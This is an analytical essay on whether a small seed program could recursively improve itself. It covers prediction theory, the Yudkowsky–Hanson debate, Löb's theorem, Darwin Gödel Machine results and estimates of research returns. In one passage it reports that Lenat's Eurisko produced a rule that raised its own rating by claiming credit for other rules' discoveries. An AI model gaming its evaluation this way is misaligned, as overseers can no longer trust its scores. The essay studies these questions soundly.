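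But another commenter pointed out that a hypothesis has to explain how the laws of physics lead to these particular images, so it also has to describe a camera, a planet and an apple. That description is probably far longer than the laws. If it took a megabyte, which one commenter thought plausible, the same calculation would give about 280 million bits, or 38 frames. That is still only a little over a second of video, so the theorem supports Yudkowsky's view that an ideal reasoner needs much less data than people do.

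The bound guarantees good predictions but not the right explanation. A predictor that assumed only a constant downward acceleration would do as well on a falling apple as one that used general relativity. The bound also doesn't determine when the errors will occur. If a camera recorded a dark room for a year before someone switched on the light, the predictor could make most of its errors after that year.

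No program that anyone can run has such a guarantee. For any computable predictor, a slightly longer program can output the opposite of each prediction. The predictor then gives each actual bit a probability of at most about one half, so its squared error is at least about a quarter at every step and the total grows without bound.

Such hostile sequences may be rare in nature. Legg shows that the hardest ones to predict are extremely slow to compute, and that a single short program can eventually learn to predict any sequence that is reasonably quick to generate. It works by running every program up to a certain length and copying the output of one that has matched the data so far. After 100 bits, this could mean running about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or more than 10^60 steps. A real agent therefore lacks the computing time to achieve Solomonoff's guarantee. A better algorithm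 could close some of the gap between real agents and that guarantee, and the gap is probably large, since even current language models read far more text than any person does.

### Choosing what to observe

The coin flipper and the Solomonoff predictor both take whatever data arrive. An agent that chooses its own experiments can sometimes learn far faster.

Suppose a material melts at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows whether a sample melts at one temperature. An agent that gets results for random temperatures needs about 2,000 tests to find the melting point to within a degree. If the agent can choose the temperatures, it needs only ten tests, because each one can halve the range. It tests 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result. Ten more tests narrow the range to a thousandth of a degree, which would take about two million random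 tests.

In this case, accuracy grows exponentially with a steady supply of experiments, and the agent no longer needs four times the data to halve its error. Yudkowsky says in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that some basic results in computer science suggest fundamentally different learning rates for those who can ask their own questions. However, the method needs tests that give a clear answer even very close to the melting point. It doesn't help with the coin of unknown bias, because every flip is the same experiment.

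Choosing experiments also lets an agent separate causes that normally occur together. Cavendish removed the wind from his experiment, which let him learn something about gravity that no number of videos of apples could have taught him. titotal's main lesson is that no amount of intelligence makes up for observations that don't isolate the thing in question. titotal still expects that an AI with the same experimental results would have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did.

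Experiments are riskier than passive observation because some can't be undone. If one of two doors locks behind whoever goes through it, and nothing beforehand reveals which, even an ideal agent may choose that door and never learn what was behind the other. Legg reports that for AIXI, the version of the ideal agent that acts, a guarantee of fast learning like Solomonoff's is impossible in some settings and an open question in others.

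In chaotic systems, exponentially better measurements bring only modest gains. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, as in the earlier example, an agent that doubled the precision of its instruments every month could forecast only two days further ahead each month. One of titotal's commenters offered astronomy as a guide to what a superintelligence could infer from limited data. Astronomers can detect a planet around another star from a slight, regular dimming of the star's light, and can make reasonable guesses about the planet's climate. They can't work out where its islands are, which the commenter attributed to chaos. titotal added that even the successful inferences depend on physics that people first learned from experiments on Earth.

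Slow processes are a different obstacle. To find out whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 70, an agent has to wait 20 years, and running a thousand trials at once doesn't shorten any of them. It might find an early sign in the blood that predicts dementia, but to trust that sign it would need existing records that cover people for long enough to show who developed the disease.

Some facts leave no trace in the data an agent can get. In an example from titotal, a camera sits in a completely dark room with its lens cap on, and a 400-megapixel sensor provides hardly more information than the one in an old Game Boy. By the data processing inequality, no analysis of the images can recover information about the room that they don't contain. The only remedy is to take off the lens cap and turn on the light.

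### Sensors and manipulators

If an agent has to run experiments, its progress may depend on how fast it can act and observe the results. Yudkowsky (2013) takes this objection seriously. Instruments and robots have improved more slowly than computers, so very fast machine researchers might spend most of their time waiting for clumsy robotic hands to finish an experiment.

He compares three fields. High-energy physics depends on particle accelerators, which are expensive and take years to build. Parts of astronomy depend on space telescopes, so astronomers who thought twice as fast might just spend more time waiting for telescope time. Mathematics is limited almost entirely by how fast people can think, and it is the field in which AI helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026.

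Yudkowsky then answers the objection by arguing that there has been little reason until now to build faster instruments, because nobody can speed up the human brains that use them. He argues that once instruments become the bottleneck, a rational agent will invest in improving them. He also points out that most laboratories close at night, whereas an accelerator runs around the clock, and infers that thinking limits most research more than equipment does.

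This is reasonable evidence about research at human speed, but as thinking gets faster, waiting for experiments takes up a larger share of the time. Suppose a project spends 80% of its time on thought and 20% waiting for experiments. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would go only five times as fast unless the agent also did fewer or quicker experiments. Yudkowsky concedes that new sensors and manipulators take longer to build than new code takes to write, and that this delay could keep an AI's growth slow enough to control, as delayed neutrons did for the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

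Finally, he replies that an agent might get around the delay by thinking. His example, as in his explosion scenario, is protein folding. If an agent could work out how proteins fold by pure reasoning, he expected molecular nanotechnology to follow very soon. He adds that a modern AI would start with vast amounts of data people have already collected, unlike a superintelligence stranded in the thirteenth century.

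AI has since gone a long way towards solving the protein problem. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most test proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. The molecular nanotechnology Yudkowsky had in mind has not followed, but AlphaFold is a narrow program that makes no plans, so this doesn't refute a prediction about a general superintelligence. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on well over 100,000 protein structures, which laboratories around the world had taken about half a century to measure, so it didn't solve the problem by pure reasoning. Its success supports both Yudkowsky's point that existing data contain much that people haven't yet extracted and Benthall's point that someone has to collect the data first.

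## How small the starting program could be

A starting program can be small because it is short, knows little, or uses little computing power, and a seed that is small in one of these ways may have to be large in another. AlphaFold, for example, started with half a century of other people's measurements. A self-improving program that starts with less has to make up the difference by searching longer, reading more, or having a cleverer design.

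In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits of code a day, might program an adult mind in fifty years, which comes to 3,000 person-years and about a billion digits. He suggested writing a child's mind instead and educating it. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who retells this in *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), estimates that the education would take less than 1% of the effort of direct programming. Even twenty years of one teacher's full attention is only 0.7% of 3,000 person-years. Turing hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." If he was right, the seed could be short, but someone would have to educate it.

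### Between natural selection and von Neumann

Natural selection produced human beings through random mutation, recombination and survival, without foresight or a model of the world. Yudkowsky therefore argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a very simple algorithm could, in principle, design a human-level mind.

Natural selection relied instead on an enormous amount of search. By one estimate that Yudkowsky mentions, it went through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before it produced humans. A computer that tested a billion designs a second would need about 32 trillion years to match the lower figure. The number typically needed could be much higher, because observers exist only on planets where evolution produced intelligence.

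Programmers have copied evolution's method in genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate designs. These have produced good radio antennas, but Yudkowsky judged in 2013 that they were nowhere near designing anything like a spider. Human engineers instead try a few well-chosen designs. By 2013 they had been working on AI for about sixty years, and they hadn't set off an intelligence explosion either.

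Yudkowsky thinks a program might succeed by searching more efficiently than evolution and trying many more possibilities than human programmers can. If it got a trillion times as much out of each trial as evolution did, it would need 10^18 trials instead of the 10^30, and the same computer could finish them in 32 years. The program could also use each improvement in its next search, whereas natural selection never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation.

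Yudkowsky's proposed upper limit on what the seed needs is a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI as good at computer science as John von Neumann that explores the subject more deeply and widely than human designers ever have. If this AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess is that the minimum is well below this, but well above a better genetic algorithm or optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster). A seed in this range might be excellent at computer science but poor at persuading people, so it wouldn't have to meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

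He says this guess comes mostly from ignorance. Researchers kept trying new combinations of clever methods and brute search, but none had set off an explosion. For such cases he suggests Laplace's rule of succession, which after n failures gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 20 failures, the chance is 4.5% for the next attempt and 83% for at least one success in the next hundred. But the rule assigns no probability to success being impossible. It would give the same figures for perpetual-motion machines, so it can't show whether a half-clever program could get started.

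Yudkowsky also describes the possibility that the seed would have to be about as capable as a human programmer. Mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at redesigning mice, and programs may be in the same position until they can do real computer science. If so, people will have to make every important improvement up to that point. Yampolskiy mentions the view, held by some critics, that only a system with more than human ability could start the process, which he calls a kind of "Catch 22".

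### A few big insights or thousands of small ones

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any small project could contain most of what makes a mind capable. He debated this with Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and some later ones.

Hanson's test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was years ahead of everyone else with an extremely general technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools hadn't made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson attributes this to the thousands of small insights that a good tool requires, which usually accumulate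 in a large community of builders and users. He doubts that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

In a 2010 post, Hanson applies the same idea to minds by comparing them to cities. New York works well because many details fit together, and nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a city that suddenly makes all the others obsolete. He thinks minds have the same kind of complexity and will also improve gradually.

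Douglas Lenat's experience seems to support him. Lenat's first well-known program, AM, explored mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of code. In 1983 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that this had worked because AM's programming language suited mathematics, so a small change to one definition often gave another interesting one. A small random change to a rule of thumb, however, usually ruins it. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, rated its rules of thumb by their results. One of its new rules soon had nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

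According to Hall, both programs eventually stopped making progress. Lenat decided that they lacked knowledge, and began a huge project called Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Hanson thought that anyone who admired Eurisko should take its creator's conclusion seriously. If knowledge matters more than architecture, a small program with a brilliant design is less likely to improve itself exponentially.

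Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained no real knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with random letters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc could do little more than some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that people couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words. Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better tools didn't improve the brains that designed them.

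Language models have since shown that both men were partly right. Their ability depends on an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would expect. But a general learning algorithm extracted the facts from that writing, without anyone entering them one by one. The algorithm receives words as arbitrary numbers, so it must learn how they relate from usage alone. The code that trains a simple language model can be a few hundred lines long. A short program can therefore acquire a great deal of knowledge, but only if it has the text and the computing power. AlphaZero learned without human examples, though it could practise using the exact rules of its games.

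Hanson's other objection is that a lone seed would be competing with a whole economy. In Yudkowsky's description of this scenario, AIs are similar enough to trade knowledge and pieces of code, and the inventor of an improvement gains more by selling it than by keeping it. He concedes that chess programs improved faster once programmers shared their code, but he still expects one project to pull ahead because he expects very fast growth. A project with a week's lead is only about 1% ahead if ability doubles every year, but 128 times ahead if it doubles every day. This argument assumes the fast growth that Hanson disputes, so it doesn't show that a seed would grow that fast.

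### Is there a threshold?

Hall asks whether there is a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this "universality", by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program. Being able to build an equal isn't enough, because people might build a human-level AI that could build only more human-level AIs.

Hall gives three arguments that no such level exists. No animal has it, since chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. The self-improving programs of the previous half century had all stalled, and sceptics used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the hope that one wouldn't. And a program that learns quickly has to favour some kinds of pattern, so it will miss others.

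On the other side, Hall points out that evolution should have stalled too. Once cells were complicated, nearly all of the vast number of possible changes were harmful, yet evolution went on to produce animals and people. Something must have kept the search manageable, and programmers might be able to copy it. Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, grow old and die, but there is no obvious limit to what science as a whole can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like a community of scientists.

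Hall concludes that universality is possible but that an average human mind may fall just short of it. Unlimited self-improvement would then require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so a takeoff would be slower than many people imagine. Such a community is much more than a few pages of code, but the seed may not need to be more capable than a single scientist-level AI, because that AI could be copied onto more hardware. The copies would all start with the same blind spots, though, and Hall's answer to the argument about learning relies on scientists having different ones.

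Hall also expected the delay to be long because programming by machine was so undeveloped. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers." But programming was among the first skilled jobs AI took on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) notes that Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while people still decided which research problems to work on.

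### What a short program can't learn to predict

Shane Legg proved that a sufficiently general predictor can't be short. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), a predictor learns a sequence of bits if all its predictions are correct from some point on. Take any number n, and suppose that a computable predictor p can learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can generate. Then

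K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof uses the program, described earlier, that outputs the opposite of each of p's predictions. Since p never learns that program's output, the program must be longer than n bits, and it is only about c bits longer than p. Legg adds that the same argument works for complexity measures that account for running time, because reversing a prediction takes almost no time.

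A seed of 10,000 characters, or a few pages of code, has at most 80,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, at least one 100,000-bit program must produce output that the seed could never learn to predict, even with unlimited time and data. A small seed could still learn some sequences more complex than itself. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever, although that sequence has a complexity of about a million bits.

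Legg also shows that the limit is nearly exact. For any n, some predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. If the laws of physics take 500 bits, as estimated, even a few pages of code would be long enough to learn them, though not all the details of the world. But Legg's predictor must be given the number of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences, which no general method can calculate. It also has to run all programs up to that length, so in practice computing power would limit such a seed long before its length did.

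Legg's theorem limits a small seed much less if the seed can take in outside information. If someone gives the seed the 100,000-bit program behind a sequence it can't learn, it can run that program. More generally, a seed that stores a megabyte of text becomes a larger predictor, with up to 8 million bits more complexity, and the limit rises with it. Seeing more of the same sequence doesn't help, because the theorem already allows the predictor to see any amount of it. The theorem remains a serious limit on a small seed that gets no outside information, because Mahoney's bound lets its complexity grow only logarithmically.

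In his thesis, Legg uses the theorem to show that some very powerful predictors exist but that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, mathematicians can't discover them by proof. A program might still find one by trial and error, but it could never prove how good the predictor was.

### Programs that contain their own description

Von Neumann thought there was a critical size below which machines can build only simpler machines. By size he meant "complication", a machine's potential to do difficult things, not its number of parts. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains how he thought a machine could get past this size.

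His machine has a constructor that can build anything from a blueprint, a copier that duplicates blueprints, a controller, and a blueprint of all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint. The constructor follows one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. The blueprint therefore doesn't have to contain a picture of itself, which would have to contain another picture, and so on forever. If the machine has an extra part, a random change to the blueprint of that part passes to all the machine's descendants. Most such changes are harmful, but natural selection can accumulate the useful ones.

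A computer program that prints its own source code can fit on one line, but it relies on a computer and an operating system that somebody else built. It also doesn't get better at anything, just as computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without becoming intelligent.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a higher threshold for language models. They define an introspective program as one that can simulate its own code for a limited number of steps. Such programs exist by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. An introspective program could simulate itself, evaluate the result, change its code and repeat. They conjecture that only a system with this ability can keep improving itself without human help. They find that current models have at most "quasi-introspection", because the models can report on some of their own behaviour but lack full access to their workings.

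Their evidence is that most self-improvement loops soon level off, and that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. This fits the conjecture but doesn't favour it much over other explanations. They acknowledge that unreliable evaluation and training on a model's own output can also stall a loop, and that training on its own output would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, so even a program with complete knowledge of its own code couldn't always determine which changes to make.

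### Proving that a successor is better

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design that would change itself only when it was certain to benefit. It starts with axioms about its hardware, code, environment and goal. While it works, part of it searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change. It can even rewrite the part that searches for proofs, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes.

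The Gödel machine's code could be fairly short, but the search would take far too long. In the version Yampolskiy describes, the machine goes through all strings of code up to some length. However fast its hardware, it has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes Schmidhuber himself on this limit.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 raises a further difficulty for improvements to the proof searcher. Let T be the formal system in which the agent writes its proofs. By Löb's theorem, if T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and can prove the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P.

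This follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove P. But the added assumption could cause a contradiction only if T did prove P, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Assuming that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, which means that T proves P.

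So an agent can't use T to prove that everything T proves is true. If it could, T would prove the statement "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that 0 = 1.

Now suppose the agent takes an action only if T proves the action safe, and it wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of actions that the agent hasn't. It could try to argue that the successor will act only when T proves an action safe, so the action will be safe. The last step assumes that whatever T proves is true, which T can't prove.

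The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if T can prove that system reliable. That successor would need an even weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Alternatively, the agent could add the reliability of T as a new axiom, but the resulting stronger system can't prove its own reliability either.

Löb's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee about self-improvement, but an agent can still improve itself. For example, it can prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps, without trusting anyone's future proofs. It could also settle for strong evidence instead of proof, much as mathematicians rely on arithmetic without an absolute proof that it is consistent.

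### Testing instead of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the requirement of proof. It argues that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved helpful in advance. A new testing tool, for example, might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the underlying model was trained. The system instead makes the change and then measures the result.

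The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its own attempts at test problems, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

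The researchers ran this for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems. On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, the best agent solved 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole ones, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

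Picking the best of many agents on a few problems tends to exaggerate the gain. On the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, over seven points more than on the full set. Most of the improvement was still real, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot even though its search used no Polyglot problems.

Two comparisons show what the loop contributed. Progress soon tapered off when the first agent made all the changes and improved agents never worked on their successors. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A system that always kept the highest scorer would have abandoned that lineage.

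This is real self-improvement, but it didn't start from a small seed. The agents could rewrite only the program around the language model. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the work, and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. The researchers showed how much the model mattered by putting other models into the finished agent without changing its code.

| Model inside the agent | SWE-bench score with the first agent's code | With the evolved code |
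|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly twice as many problems as o3-mini when both used the same evolved code, but did no better than o3-mini when both used the original code. The better result therefore depended on both the model and the evolved code. The small program could improve a great deal, but what it could achieve depended on a huge model that it hadn't built and couldn't change. A single run took about two weeks.

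Later designs let the loop change more of itself or choose better what to keep. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, because an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this rating would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the rating from the few descendants it has built. Live-SWE-Agent makes itself new tools in the middle of a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

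*Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent edit another part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that had been fixed, the handwritten procedure for deciding what to change next. The fixed procedure limited the system to coding, where getting better at the test problems also makes an agent better at rewriting itself. An agent that got better at translating poetry, for example, would not get better at rewriting itself. With an editable procedure, the agent can work on how it improves itself separately from how well it does its task.

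All these systems still need a way to tell whether a change has helped. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them measure improvement against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests. Results were strongest when a formal checker could verify the answers and weakest when a model had to judge its own work.

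## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

If a seed can tell which changes help, it can improve itself many times. Whether this growth is exponential depends on how its rate of improvement changes as it gets better.

### The growth exponent

A common way to model this is

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the agent's ability on some scale, k sets the overall speed, and the growth exponent p determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p − 1). Growth is exponential if this rate stays constant, which happens only when p is exactly 1. By the time A has grown 1,024-fold, the rate has doubled if p is 1.1, because 1,024^0.1 = 2, and halved if p is 0.9.

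The table gives A for three exponents, with k = 1 and A = 1 at the start.

| Growth exponent p | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 58 | 613 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 8,103 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |

For p = 0.9, the solution is A = (1 + t/10)^10, which is finite at every date. For p = 1.1, it is A = 1/(1 − t/10)^10, which goes to infinity as t approaches ten years.

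Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case because, unless p is exactly 1, growth eventually stops being exponential. By that strict standard, an agent would almost never improve itself exponentially. But the difference may take a long time to become large. After one year, the top and bottom rows differ by only about 10%.

Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance is constant, which corresponds to p = 1. Benthall assumes that it rises, which corresponds to an exponent that falls from 1 towards 0 as the agent improves. Researchers drawing on growth economics have tried to estimate p from data instead.

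### A model of research

Their starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68%. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage growth rate for a fixed number of researchers halves each time technology doubles. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so progress is slower than exponential. In this model, human technology has kept growing exponentially only because the number of researchers has grown too.

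Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that A measures how much research labour a given amount of computing power can supply. With an amount C of computing power, L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the earlier equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The growth exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. The literature often uses r for both p and λ/β, but they are different numbers. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the returns ratio is 2 and the growth exponent is only 1.1.

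The returns ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after eight months.

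Ideas get harder to find in both the fizzle and the explosion. Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of AI researchers, which doubles each time. The returns ratio is 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.71 in the explosion.

Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about 30-fold in under a year.

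The weakest step in this derivation is L = CA, which treats a more efficient AI as a larger number of equally good researchers. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares AI agents to a robot that is cheap to run but can reach only the low apples. It estimates that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice didn't give two weeks' worth. Tadepalli (2026) similarly objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that if quantity could always replace quality, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models.

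The objection applies in both directions. A million copies of a mediocre agent may achieve much less than the equation implies, but an agent that becomes more intelligent may achieve much more than one that only becomes cheaper to run.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

No AI laboratory yet runs without human researchers, so all the estimates come from periods when people did most of the work. In Jones's model, technology grows at a steady percentage rate only if L^λ grows at the same rate as A^β. In that case, the returns ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and researchers can estimate it if they can measure both.

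The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the records of Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how many rating points each update adds. The researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated a returns ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is just below the threshold but close enough that the true value could be above it.

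Epoch AI's central estimates are above 1 in four other fields: image recognition, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles. But each estimate is based on a single data point, an average rate of progress over several years, so Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight.

Eth and Davidson build on these numbers. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general, whose median efficiency grew by 28% a year on problems with large datasets. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which implies a ratio of 4. After allowing for gains that such figures miss, such as better tools built around a model and new abilities, their best guess is 1 to 4. Because historical progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, they lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. These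 adjustments are judgements, some as large as a factor of two, so the data don't determine whether the ratio is above or below 1.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), also from Forethought, has a central estimate of 1.2. This paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement adds little evidence.

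Ho and Whitfill (2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*) measured research effort by counting published papers, and got a central estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a 90% range entirely above 1. This is the most favourable recent result for an explosion. But a count of papers on language models leaves out ideas that came from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on residual connections, a technique that came largely from work on image recognition.

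They also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the ratio is about 0.96, half the figure from counting papers. They think that if experiments need computing power and its supply isn't growing, every estimate falls to about a third of its value, which puts them all below 1.

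| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, based on image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

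Most of these studies measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on how much it takes to run one. This matters because the threshold of 1 assumes that research labour grows in proportion to A. If A measures training efficiency and research labour grows only as the square root of A, the growth exponent is 1 + λ/2 − β, so the returns ratio has to exceed 2. None of the central estimates in the table is that high. If labour grew as the square of A, the ratio would only have to exceed 0.5.

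Tadepalli relies mainly on running costs, which he estimates from the falling price of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He combines this with three estimates of training efficiency and gets a ratio of 1.07, which means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. That is barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

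He adds a separate condition for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both efficiency and this share to grow fast enough. Otherwise, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, or the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks as the share grows.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, a statistic from the evaluation organisation METR. It is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Three doublings would leave about 6% of that work to people. This gives a capability ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold, though its 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

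When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The studies he relies on give rates of efficiency progress that differ by a factor of about ten, and some of his growth rates cover different years. His more robust finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws.

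*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast an explosion would be if the higher estimates are right. It averages Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

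A value of 1.40 for λ is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones introduced λ to represent wasted duplication and expected it to be at most 1. The data constrain the ratio of λ to β more tightly than either number alone. Keeping the ratio but setting λ to 1 gives β = 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months. So the forecast of rapid acceleration doesn't depend on λ being 1.40, but it requires the ratio to stay near 1.4 through about a dozen doublings. Chan and colleagues accept that the ratio must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows when that will happen.

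For the whole economy, the ratio is much lower. Epoch AI estimates it at about 0.25 for the United States, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which gives 0.31. A ratio below 1 means that the loop can't keep up its pace by itself, but growing inputs from outside can still make progress very fast. The same paper calculates that if the effective number of AI researchers grew fivefold every year, technology could advance about 50-fold in a decade, which is more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

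### How long each round takes

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes progress that keeps accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power from capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. In models based on kA^p, both happen when p is above 1. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an agent's progress could keep accelerating without its capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time.

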